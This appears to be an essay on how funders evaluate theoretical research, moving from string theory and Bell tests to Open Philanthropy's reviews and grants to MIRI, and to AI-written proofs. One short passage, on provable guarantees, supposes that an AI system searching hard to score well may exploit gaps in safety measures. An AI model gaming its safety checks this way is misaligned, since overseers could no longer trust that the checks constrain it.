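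Polchinski replied that physicists had moved to string theory because it produced results. He cited new ways to calculate the quantum behaviour of black holes and a surprising link to experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where physicists smash nuclei together to make a hot plasma. Some properties of the plasma fit a model of a black hole with extra dimensions better than they fit the expected particle model. In *Response to review of The Trouble with Physics by Joe Polchinski*, Smolin (2007) answered that the black hole calculation relied on a symmetry the real plasma lacks, so the match might have nothing to do with string theory.

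Polchinski also said that leading researchers in cosmology and particle physics had taken up ideas from string theory. This is his best evidence against Smolin. A cosmologist with tenure doesn't need to please a hiring committee, so if she starts using string theory, she probably finds it useful. But Polchinski didn't say how many such researchers there were, and a cosmologist can find a mathematical tool useful even if nature contains no strings.

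The two men disagreed about whether string theory had already failed a test. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which implies that empty space has positive energy. Smolin wrote that physicists had widely understood string theory to rule this out. Polchinski said there had never been such a prediction. Smolin conceded that he knew of no particular string theorist who had made it, which weakens his claim considerably. Without a prediction, though, the discovery doesn't do much to support string theory either.

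In *Science or Sociology?* (2007), Polchinski accepted that social pressures exist and that people trained only in string theory might find it harder to change subject. Smolin still thought string theory worth exploring. Much of the remaining disagreement was about how long a field should commit a large share of its resources to an approach that may not succeed for generations.

### What hiring and grant data could settle

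Smolin's count of three appointments is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out how many people applied. If 300 string theorists and 10 people from rival approaches had applied, and universities had hired 90 of the string theorists and three of the others, both groups would have had the same 30% chance. Smolin could answer that only ten people from rival approaches applied because other students had seen who got jobs and avoided those approaches. To test that, someone would have to follow graduate students of similar ability from before they chose a subject.

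*Early Career Issues in Particle Physics* (2026) uses the "rumor mill", a list of academic jobs that physicists maintain themselves. It finds that the number of theorists hired varies sharply from year to year, and that theorists become professors an average of five to six years after the doctorate. But its job categories, such as colliders, dark matter and neutrinos, don't distinguish between approaches to quantum gravity.

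A young theorist has five to six years to impress several hiring committees, and that time limit may matter more than any count of appointments. In a popular subject she can find co-authors, open problems of the right size and people who will cite her papers. If she starts a new approach alone, she may have nothing to show before her last contract ends. The time limit would therefore push people towards popular subjects even if every committee were fair.

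The timing of string theory's rise supports Polchinski, because string theorists won people over in 1984 without any control over posts or panels. It is weaker evidence about what happened afterwards, since an approach can become dominant through its results and then stay dominant through hiring.

A funder could test the charge about panels fairly cheaply by giving the same quantum gravity proposals to one panel of string theorists and another of physicists from rival approaches. If each panel mostly preferred its own approach, that would show that who sits on a panel matters a great deal, but not which panel was right.

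### Dawid's three arguments

Richard Dawid, a philosopher who trained as a physicist, argued in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that string theorists have some good reasons for trusting their theory. His three arguments draw on evidence about how physicists arrived at a theory and on the history of similar theories. According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), at least two of the arguments must hold at once to give a theory significant support.

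The cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk objected to this kind of reasoning in the journal *Nature* in 2014. They wanted physicists to say what evidence would persuade them to give up a theory. If no evidence would, Ellis and Silk did not consider the theory scientific. They feared that relaxing this demand would damage public trust in science, and they suggested that some physics departments reconsider how much speculative work they did.

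This is a good objection to calling string theory confirmed, but it is less helpful to a funder, who has to decide what to support before the evidence exists. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), the physicist Carlo Rovelli accepts that scientists use arguments like Dawid's for a "preliminary appraisal" of theories, but thinks they are far too weak to show that a theory is reliable. A grant panel only needs a preliminary appraisal, so the arguments could still be useful to it if they are any good.

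The **no-alternatives argument** is that if many able people have looked for another theory that explains the same things and found none, perhaps few exist, and the one they have is more likely to be true. But there may be an alternative that nobody has thought of. Rovelli adds that string theory already has rivals. The physicist Daniele Oriti notes in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) that careful physicists usually claim only that their theory is the best available.

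Failing to find alternatives to a theory supports it more when the search is thorough. Suppose we think it equally likely that there are few possible theories, in which case ours has a 50% chance of being true, or many, in which case it has a 5% chance. Overall, it has a 27.5% chance. Now suppose physicists look for alternatives and find none. If that would happen 90% of the time when there are few and 60% of the time when there are many, the chance that ours is true rises only to 32%. If a more thorough search would find none just 10% of the time when there are many, the chance would rise to 45.5%.

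If nobody is paid to look for alternatives, finding none is about equally likely either way, and the chance stays at 27.5%. A funder that supports only string theory therefore can't use the lack of alternatives as a reason to support it. Oriti similarly argues that physicists should deliberately develop competing theories.

A theory gains support if it explains something it wasn't designed to explain. String theorists cite the entropy of black holes, roughly a count of the hidden arrangements inside one, which their theory reproduces for certain kinds of black hole even though nobody built it to do so. But the entropy formula comes from other theoretical work, and nobody has measured the entropy itself, so the match shows that two sets of theoretical ideas agree. Georgi and Glashow's theory also explained an apparent coincidence, but its simplest version turned out to be false.

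**The record of similar theories.** Physicists developed the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and the three forces other than gravity, partly because they saw no good alternative, and experiments then confirmed it. The same kind of judgement may work again. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) calls the Standard Model and Einstein's general relativity awkward precedents. One reason to agree is that both could soon be compared with observations. Einstein's theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit as soon as he finished it in 1915.

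Polchinski preferred the example of atoms, which were confirmed a century after the first scientific arguments for them. Smolin replied that atoms were a general idea for most of that time, and that detailed theories of the atom found support almost at once. A fair record would also have to include theories that seemed just as promising but failed, which people remember less well. Nobody has a complete list, so Polchinski's argument has the same weakness as the story of Wiles.

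Rovelli thinks experiments have already counted against string theory. Many string theorists had expected the Large Hadron Collider to find a new family of particles, and it didn't. String theory can survive without particles light enough for the collider to make, but if finding them would have raised our confidence in it, not finding them has to lower it.

The arguments seem useful but modest guides to what to fund. An unexpected explanation is a decent reason to fund more work on a theory. None of the three arguments is a good reason to stop funding rival theories, and the first is weak unless somebody funds those rivals.

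### Bell's theorem and John Clauser

Physicists once had a flawed proof that there was no alternative to standard quantum mechanics, which gives only probabilities for many measurements. Einstein suspected that particles have further properties that fix the results in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no theory with such properties could reproduce quantum mechanics, but David Bohm constructed one in 1952. John Bell, a physicist at CERN, later showed that von Neumann's proof depended on an assumption that such a theory had no reason to satisfy.

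In 1964 Bell found a way to test the question. In a version that John Clauser and three colleagues published in 1969, two distant experimenters each receive one particle of a pair. The first measures either A or A′, the second either B or B′, and every result is +1 or −1. If all four results were fixed in advance, and neither experimenter's choice affected the other's particle, this sum would have a definite value for every pair:

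AB − AB′ + A′B + A′B′ = A(B − B′) + A′(B + B′)

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The sum is therefore always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs can't be more than 2. Quantum mechanics predicts that it can reach about 2.83.

Hardly anyone noticed Bell's paper at first, because it appeared in a new journal that soon closed and most physicists thought the founders of quantum mechanics had settled the questions it raised decades earlier. Clauser, a graduate student at Columbia, wanted to do the experiment, but his adviser thought it was a waste of time. Clauser later recalled that Richard Feynman threw him out of his office for suggesting that quantum mechanics needed testing.

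Clauser got the chance to run the test through one senior physicist's discretion. Charles Townes had hired him at Berkeley to do radio astronomy and let him spend part of his time on it. In 1972 Clauser and Stuart Freedman, a doctoral student, reported that pairs of photons broke Bell's limit, as quantum mechanics predicted. Clauser still couldn't get a permanent university post in physics, and he went to work on plasmas at a national laboratory. In 2022, 32 years after Bell died, Clauser shared the Nobel Prize with Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger, who had done better versions of the experiment and helped turn such pairs into a tool for quantum communication.

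Reviewers in 1970 could have judged feasibility by checking Bell's short proof and Clauser's method. But they would probably have rejected the work because they expected quantum mechanics to pass the test and saw little point in confirming it. They were right about the result but underestimated what physicists would learn by taking the question seriously, and the subject's low status gave them little reason to examine it more closely.

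Clauser's case suggests that a funder shouldn't reject a cheap test of a fundamental question just because everybody is confident of the answer. It doesn't justify funding every idea that physicists look down on, because his proposal had a clear question with two possible answers, which most neglected ideas lack.

### A funder for neglected questions

In 2005 the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre founded the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), with money from the John Templeton Foundation, to support work on the foundations of physics that ordinary funders were unlikely to pay for. Its first competition, in 2006, gave about $2 million to 30 projects. The average grant was about $67,000, roughly what NSF paid Williams each year, and enough to free a theorist's time or pay part of a postdoc's salary.

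In FQxI's large competitions, applicants first send a short outline, and those who pass write a full proposal for outside experts to review. Applicants have to show that the work is foundational and unconventional as well as sound. Many rounds have a theme, such as the nature of time or the physics of information. FQxI also runs essay contests that anyone can enter, and a jury chooses the winners.

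A reviewer can usually judge whether a question is foundational, but has more trouble telling whether an ordinary funder would have rejected the proposal. An applicant with a fairly normal project has a reason to make it sound stranger than it is. By choosing themes, FQxI also decides which neglected questions get attention in a given year, and a theorist with a different question has to wait or adapt it to the theme. The experts who review the proposals come from the same profession as other funders' reviewers.

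Still, FQxI asks these experts to apply different criteria. A DOE reviewer who thinks a proposal on the meaning of quantum mechanics is sound can reasonably mark it down for having little to do with DOE's mission. The same reviewer has no such reason at FQxI, where the proposal competes with others of its kind.

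## How alignment funders have judged theoretical work so far

Funders of theoretical alignment research started without an established profession to draw on, unlike the Foundational Questions Institute, which can put its unusual questions to physicists whom other funders already trust. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, considered supporting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied alignment mainly through mathematics. Open Philanthropy knew of few people clearly qualified to assess the work, so it organised an unusually thorough review and published its reasons.

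MIRI began in 2000 and spent years writing and speaking about the risks of advanced AI. It turned to full-time technical research only in 2013. By 2016 it was spending nearly $2 million a year, and Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to grant it as much as $1.5 million a year.

### The reviewers and their questions

Open Philanthropy judged MIRI by recent results and did not ask for a project proposal. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months it considered particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff, which would help show whether further recruits were likely to do good work. It also avoided older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of the four technical advisers who would review the results.

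The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four advisers read each paper MIRI had written. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight people from outside, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up its fifth result, on "logical induction", so it presented the work in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk.

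Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. An NSF program officer with 100 proposals a year would need about five years to spend that long on each one. Finally, the staff and advisers met for a day to discuss what they had read.

The outside reviewers and the advisers answered different questions, which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained in an email. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reprinted the email in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). The outside reviewers would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. They did not have to say whether the work would make AI safer. The advisers would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, whatever they thought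 of that agenda, and how much additional results of this kind would reduce the risk from AI.

Beckstead's division meant that a computer scientist could assess the mathematics without having an opinion about AI risk. Open Philanthropy also asked the outsiders to describe the difficulty of the work by how long it would take others to make comparable progress. They could write, for example, that a graduate student would need a month, or that only a few people in the field could do it in six months. Such answers are easier to compare than NSF's verbal grades.

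### Where the reviewers disagreed

Most of the work concerned logical uncertainty. One reviewer explained the problem with a digit of π that nobody has calculated. In traditional probability theory, the statement "this digit is 7" has a probability of either 0 or 1, because the digit is already fixed. Someone who can't do the calculation would more sensibly say 1/10. MIRI was looking for general rules for assigning sensible probabilities to such statements.

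The exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on programs that update themselves. Such a program should check that a new version is safe before installing it, and the new version should be able to check the next one. But Gödel's theorems show that a sufficiently general logical system can't prove its own consistency, so a program can't simply prove that a successor with the same logic is trustworthy. Fallenstein and Kumar's method allows a chain of such checks of any length chosen in advance, but it assumes that certain enormous infinite sets exist, and longer chains need stronger assumptions.

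Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains reviews of the three finished papers:

| Paper | Outsiders on how hard it would be to match | Advisers on its promise for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL (self-updating programs) | About 20 people in the world could start at once, and would need well under a year | One: fairly typical. Another: less promising than usual |
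| Inductive Coherence (logical uncertainty) | No estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and less promising than usual |
| Asymptotic Convergence (logical uncertainty) | One: a couple of weeks for an expert, and a month or two to write it up correctly. Another: a day or two for a competent graduate student | "No special claim to relevance" or less promising than usual |

The outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper called it an important milestone, although Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. One adviser thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but found it unexciting as safety research. The adviser expected future AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, so difficulties in proving theorems about themselves would hardly affect them. Reviewers in pure mathematics who admire a theorem usually want to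 see more like it, but an alignment funder can't rely on that admiration, because excellent mathematics may concern a different kind of AI system from the ones people build.

The sharpest disagreement was about *Asymptotic Convergence*. The paper studies a program that predicts the results of computations, some of which take so long that the program has to wait longer and longer to find out whether it was right. In one reviewer's example, the answer to question *n* arrives after eⁿ steps, so after a million steps the program has seen only 13 answers, far too few to tell which method of prediction works best. The paper therefore assumes that one of the predictors available to the program is ideal, though the program doesn't know which, and proves that the program's predictions eventually become as good as that predictor's.

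The first outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof and couldn't confirm the result, but suspected that it could be repaired with considerable effort. The reviewer also listed nine related papers and theses, and pointed out that some earlier results already covered delays that grow without limit. The second reviewer thought the main result was very easy and knew of no other paper on such delays, though a literature search could have settled that point.

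But both reviewers concluded that the paper contributed little. Their disagreement would have mattered more to a funder judging whether MIRI's researchers were competent than to one judging whether this result was important.

*Inductive Coherence* proposes a way for a program to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as it runs longer. One outsider objected that the running time is doubly exponential. If it grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, for instance, the program needs about four billion steps when *n* is 5, and four billion times as many when *n* is 6. An adviser worried that although the method is guaranteed to behave well eventually, a real system has to act after a limited time and could be dangerously overconfident at that point. The adviser preferred research that fixes known faults in existing learning methods, but thought it very possible that they had misunderstood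 the result.

### Why Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that MIRI's research agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research the funder might support. It summed up its advisers' view by comparing everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

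Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It instead awarded $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as the largest grant it had received so far.

Open Philanthropy's case for funding MIRI at all rested mostly on reasons other than its papers. MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values in detail as early as 2001, when very few others were writing about it. It had also inspired or helped other researchers whose work Open Philanthropy valued. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about safety measures, and Open Philanthropy thought the field would benefit from people who look for ways that standard approaches could go wrong. A small part of the reasoning was that MIRI's senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review and deserved something for it.

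Open Philanthropy also thought its reviewers might be wrong. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. He may have understood it better, but people who study a subject for years are often those who found it promising from the start, so his optimism is weaker evidence than it seems.

Doubt about the reviewers is a reasonable argument for a modest grant, but if a funder always accepts it, no review can count against an obscure field. Open Philanthropy set a limit. It expected to renew the grant after a year, but was unlikely to keep renewing it two or three years later without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

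Open Philanthropy thought it could have defended giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount partly because it best signalled its attitude. It expected to give similar sums to academics in the field who were strong but not the strongest. It also had worries that no technical review would have revealed. MIRI had little experience with machine learning, and Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

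### MIRI's reply

Soares agreed with nearly everything written by the second reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence*, who estimated that the work would take a graduate student a day or two. He also admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications of the steps the first reviewer had questioned.

Soares had a good answer to one technical question. The first reviewer had asked why the paper didn't just use a standard method, which gives more weight to whichever predictors have done best so far. Soares pointed to an example in the paper where this method fails. The questions come in longer and longer batches, and one coin toss per batch decides whether its answers are all 0 or all 1. After a long batch of 1s, the method gives the most weight to a predictor that always predicts 1, although the next batch depends on a new toss. An ERC panel could have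 asked the applicant about this at the interview, but here the answer came only after the reviews were finished.

More generally, Soares argued that *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* are interesting mainly as a pair. The method in the first respects logical relationships, so the probabilities it gives to two statements known to be incompatible never add up to more than 1. The method in the second learns from patterns, so after enough digits of π it gives a distant digit the same probability of being a 3 as of being a 5. MIRI had found that the simplest ways of achieving these two aims didn't work together, and its attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Soares had thought of the two papers as a single result, but Open Philanthropy sent them out as two. It also didn't send out another paper he had suggested, which he thought had at least a 40% chance of being well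 received by outsiders, a better chance than any of those it did send.

He traced the remaining disagreement to two judgements that no paper could settle. He thought it would be very hard to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he was more hopeful than the advisers that basic research could change what kind of AI people build first. He also dismissed the complaint about running time, because the existing theories of ideal reasoning can't be computed at all and he saw a method that can be, even if it takes absurdly long, as progress.

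Before the review, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued against looking for difficulty. He expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, so a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He may well be right about some good ideas, but reviewers react the same way to trivial ones, so their reaction doesn't help a funder tell the two apart.

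### What the predictions were worth

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave *Inductive Coherence* a 20% chance of a good reception from the outside reviewers, Fallenstein and Kumar's paper 10%, and *Asymptotic Convergence* 8%. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper got the warmest outside review of the three. Soares correctly expected reviewers to complain that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored standard simplifications. He would have been quite surprised if anyone had called its result incorrect, but one reviewer found that the proof didn't establish it.

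MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If so, an unfavorable review is very weak evidence that the research lacks value. Suppose reviewers call a paper good 20% of the time when the research is valuable and 10% of the time when it isn't. A funder who thought the research had a 50% chance of being valuable should lower that to about 47% after an unfavorable review.

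Open Philanthropy knew about this prediction when it weighed the reviews. It saw no better way to judge MIRI's progress, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI's staff and other researchers. The prediction also doesn't fully explain Open Philanthropy's doubts, which remained after Dewey's 100 hours of work and many conversations with MIRI's staff. In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of the research, *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, which he did not consider final.

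### One enthusiastic reviewer

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for raising its support sooner than it had expected. It had made several other grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like an endorsement of MIRI's approach above all others. It had also received a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction.

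The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. Others in the field generally considered the reviewer outstanding, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers agreed. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It remained sceptical on balance because of its own advisers' views, but it was now more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable.

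Open Philanthropy treated this review somewhat like one of the Villum Foundation's wild cards, although it said it would not generally make such a grant based on one review. A funder that averaged its reviewers' scores would probably have ignored the review. The reviewer had better evidence than the 2016 reviewers, because MIRI had by then written up the result it considered its best.

A funder who keeps asking researchers about a paper will eventually find one who is excited by it, even if the paper is weak. If each outstanding researcher had a 10% chance of being excited by a paper whatever its merits, a funder who asked eight would have a 57% chance of finding at least one who was. Open Philanthropy did not report how many people it asked, so we can't tell how surprising it was to find this one.

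In *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Open Philanthropy had explained a $500,000 grant at length but justified one more than seven times as large with a very brief account of an anonymous expert's opinion. The logical induction paper had still not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal about two years after the critic first saw it online.

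The complaint about the explanation is fair. NSF's reviewers are anonymous too, but Williams could read and post their reviews of his proposals, whereas Open Philanthropy only summarised this reviewer's opinion. The delay in publication is a weaker point, since mathematics journals are slow. The critic also noted that the grant was more than double an ERC Starting Grant, but it paid for a large part of an organisation, while an ERC grant supports one researcher's project.

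Open Philanthropy set the amount by a rule of thumb rather than by the review. It usually provides no more than half of an organisation's funding, so that the organisation doesn't depend on it too heavily. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere. MIRI's other donors therefore had some influence over the size of the grant, though they took no part in the review.

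### A committee that divided the money

Open Philanthropy later changed how it sized its grants to MIRI and several other organisations, using a method described in its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*. A small committee of staff and outside advisers, familiar with the organisations, read their submissions and discussed them. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some of it, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals.

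Because the committee averaged sums of money instead of scores, a group that divided the committee could still get a smaller grant. Suppose five members are dividing $10 million, and one would give $5 million to a group of theorists while the other four would give it nothing. The group gets $1 million. If the members had scored the group and funded only those above a cut-off, the four sceptics would have left it with nothing. Averaging money works less well for a group that needs a minimum sum to do anything useful, since $1 million may be too little to carry out the plan that the one supporter liked.

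Open Philanthropy used the committee to set the size of its 2019 grant to MIRI and of its 2020 grant, which was $7,703,750 over two years. Including money left from the earlier grant, MIRI (2020) expected to receive $4.38 million a year, nearly nine times the 2016 grant. That was roughly 60% of MIRI's planned budget, above the half that Open Philanthropy usually treated as its limit.

The public explanations got shorter as the grants grew. For the 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the figure came from combining the committee members' judgements. If its opinion of the research had hardly changed, something else must have justified the increase, such as a larger budget to divide or MIRI's plans to grow. Each member may have had good reasons for their vote, but because the figure was an average, nobody had to write down why it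 should be $7.7 million and not $3 million. Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two in-house teams.

### A panel that read proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, was an early funder of alignment research that judged projects rather than organisations. In 2015 it invited researchers to submit proposals and had a review panel choose among them, much as NSF does. According to *Open Philanthropy's Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the meeting where the panel settled the awards and concentrated on the proposals whose chances depended on how much money Open Philanthropy added. They decided on $1,186,000, which was enough to fund every proposal that the panel had put in its strongest group.

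At the ERC, the budget determines how many top-rated proposals win. In this case, Open Philanthropy decided how much to give after seeing how many good proposals there were. A panel then doesn't have to choose between proposals of nearly equal merit, but only a funder with money to spare can work this way, and the panel can get more money by judging proposals leniently.

One of the institute's grants went to Ramana Kumar to continue the work on self-updating programs he had begun with Fallenstein. The subject therefore won support both from a panel that read a proposal and from a funder that read the finished paper but doubted its relevance. Soares reported that by September 2016 the project was going slowly because the proof-checking software Kumar was building on needed further development.

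## Which practices carry over to alignment funding, and which do not

A funder of work like Kumar's can pay a logician to check the proofs, but the logician can't say whether future AI systems will resemble the programs in those proofs. Panels in pure mathematics rarely face that kind of question. Funders of pure mathematics and theoretical physics can also find judges with no stake in the decision, applicants with long records, and universities that pay those applicants' salaries. They make many awards, can wait decades for results, and count a good theorem as a success whatever comes of it. An alignment funder shares only some of these advantages, though it can find partial substitutes for most of the others.

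### Correct proofs about the wrong systems

Alignment theorists can adopt the mathematicians' standard of correctness unchanged, because a proof about an AI system is still a proof. They can also write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer confirm that every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. Voevodsky's faulty lemma could not have passed such a check. A funder can accept a theorem that passes it even from a stranger, which would help people like Yitang Zhang.

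People still have to read computer-checked proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company's commentary on some proofs by an OpenAI model, warns that a proof may depend on added axioms, or that its formal statement may not match the claim made in words. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) says that a Lean check can't establish that a result is new or important.

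In alignment, whether a theorem's assumptions fit real AI systems is a bigger worry than whether its proof is correct. A Lean version of MIRI's *Asymptotic Convergence* would have settled the doubts about its main proof, but it would not have shown whether any real AI system contains the ideal predictor that the theorem assumes. John von Neumann's argument about quantum mechanics also failed because of an assumption.

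Some alignment researchers think that theory can do without experiments for now, much as mathematics does. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) defends research on the mathematics of systems that pursue goals, the kind of work MIRI did. Experiments on powerful agents are impossible because such agents don't exist yet. Altair compares the research to the theory of computation, which people could largely work out by thinking once they had the idea of a computing machine. The post doesn't advise funders, but if Altair is right, they have no experiments to go by and must judge theorists roughly as mathematics panels do, by their questions, partial results and past work.

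In a comment on Altair's post, aysja makes the best argument for taking the risk. Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity all began as philosophical or mathematical thinking. Most such thinking leads nowhere, but so do most experiments, and aysja believes the few successes account for a very large share of scientific progress.

The UK government's AI Security Institute quotes a supporter of its Alignment Project fund as saying that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution must be "robust to optimization pressure". An AI system that searches hard for a way to score well may find a gap in a safety measure that testers missed. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, but the same search could lead the system to a case where the assumptions fail.

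An anonymous critic in the same discussion, who admits to being an outsider to AI safety, thinks this whole approach is a mistake because for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, vastly more look similar but don't, and only observation can tell them apart. Einstein's theories and the others on aysja's list survived because people tested them. The critic also points out that researchers can already study two kinds of partly goal-directed system, humans and current AI models. If a theory explains nothing about either, it may not explain anything about the AI that companies eventually build.

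Turing worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a modern one, so the critic goes too far in claiming that theory without experiments has always failed. But it is fair to ask whether intelligence has a theory as neat as computation does. The critic quotes Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, who notes that planets turned out to follow simple equations, while someone looking for an equation for successful startups might waste years on elegant simplifications. Nobody knows whether intelligence is more like the motion of planets or the success of startups.

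A funder can leave this question open and ask each applicant to list what the theorem assumes about AI systems and to say, for each assumption, what evidence from an existing system would cast doubt on it. An applicant who can't think of any evidence may still deserve money, but funding her is riskier.

### Records in a young field

A mathematics panel can sometimes read twenty years of an applicant's theorems. Alignment theory is too young for that, since even MIRI turned to full-time technical research only in 2013. A funder therefore has to rely on a few recent papers or on what applicants achieved in other fields.

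In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the first option. He says that people who earned their reputations in fields where everyone can quickly tell good results from bad may do much worse without that feedback. In his view, they probably don't know where the real difficulties in alignment are, and funders can't tell whether their work is good. He thinks the field has no way of recognising real progress, so a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise". This is the most serious objection to copying mathematics funders, because it applies to the judges as well as the applicants.

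Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people, especially if they are young, interested and well read, have a better chance of contributing to alignment than somebody picked at random. Smale's move from topology to chaos theory also suggests that some ability carries over. But mathematicians could judge Smale's new results by their usual standards, and Yudkowsky would say that alignment lacks such standards.

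Yudkowsky would have more hope in a credible promise to pay a lot of money for good work after somebody has done it. A finished result is easier to judge than to predict. His own complaint still applies, though, because somebody must recognise the good work, and he thinks almost nobody can. The theorist would also have no income while she does the work.

### What AI-written proofs do to a publication list

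Recent theorems have a newer problem, which is that AI can now do much of the work of writing a mathematical paper. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had largely written. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot.

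Nobody outside OpenAI had verified most of the results when they appeared. About 42% of the main ones had Lean proofs. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some to be wrong, perhaps seriously.

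Even so, a good theorem has become weaker evidence of its author's skill. One manuscript claims a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who proved it would get "an instant Fields Medal" (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). If the proof holds up, funders can no longer assume that only an extraordinary mathematician could produce such a result.

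Applicants couldn't use OpenAI's unreleased model, but they already had other AI models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that mathematicians acknowledged using AI in 4% of new preprints in April 2026 and 25% in August. In 6% of the preprints, they credited AI with a substantial research contribution. These figures count only disclosed use. OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that claiming human authorship of a fully AI-generated proof would be a misrepresentation, but a funder can't easily detect this from a CV.

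The loss of information could be large. Suppose one applicant in five is a strong theorist, and that without AI 60% of strong theorists and 5% of the others could prove a certain kind of theorem within a year. An applicant who had proved one would have a 75% chance of being strong. If AI raises those rates to 80% and 40%, that chance falls to 33%. A Lean proof would not change this calculation, because it verifies the theorem without showing whether the applicant or an AI found it.

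Older papers are as informative as ever, which gives established mathematicians another advantage over beginners. For newer work, the ERC's interview looks like the best substitute for papers as evidence. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts were so badly explained that a senior mathematician said he would have thrown one out as a journal editor (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)). An applicant who can explain why her proof works, and which assumption she could drop, shows understanding that she couldn't simply copy from such a manuscript.

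Panels might also give more weight to the choice of question, as long as people still make that choice. Mathematicians told Scientific American that some of OpenAI's problems were so specialised that they suspected the model had posed them itself.

All this is bad for funders who use theorems to pick people, but it may be good for alignment research. If proofs become easy to produce, theorists can spend more of their time on definitions and assumptions, which MIRI's reviewers had doubts about.

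### Finding judges without a stake

An alignment funder can find plenty of disinterested people to judge whether a proof is correct and how hard it was. It has more trouble finding such people to judge whether the proof is relevant to alignment, because those who have thought hardest about that are often applicants, their colleagues, or employees of AI companies.

AISI's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its first stage assessed feasibility alongside relevance, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, whereas the ERC now leaves feasibility until later. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the project's full proposals.

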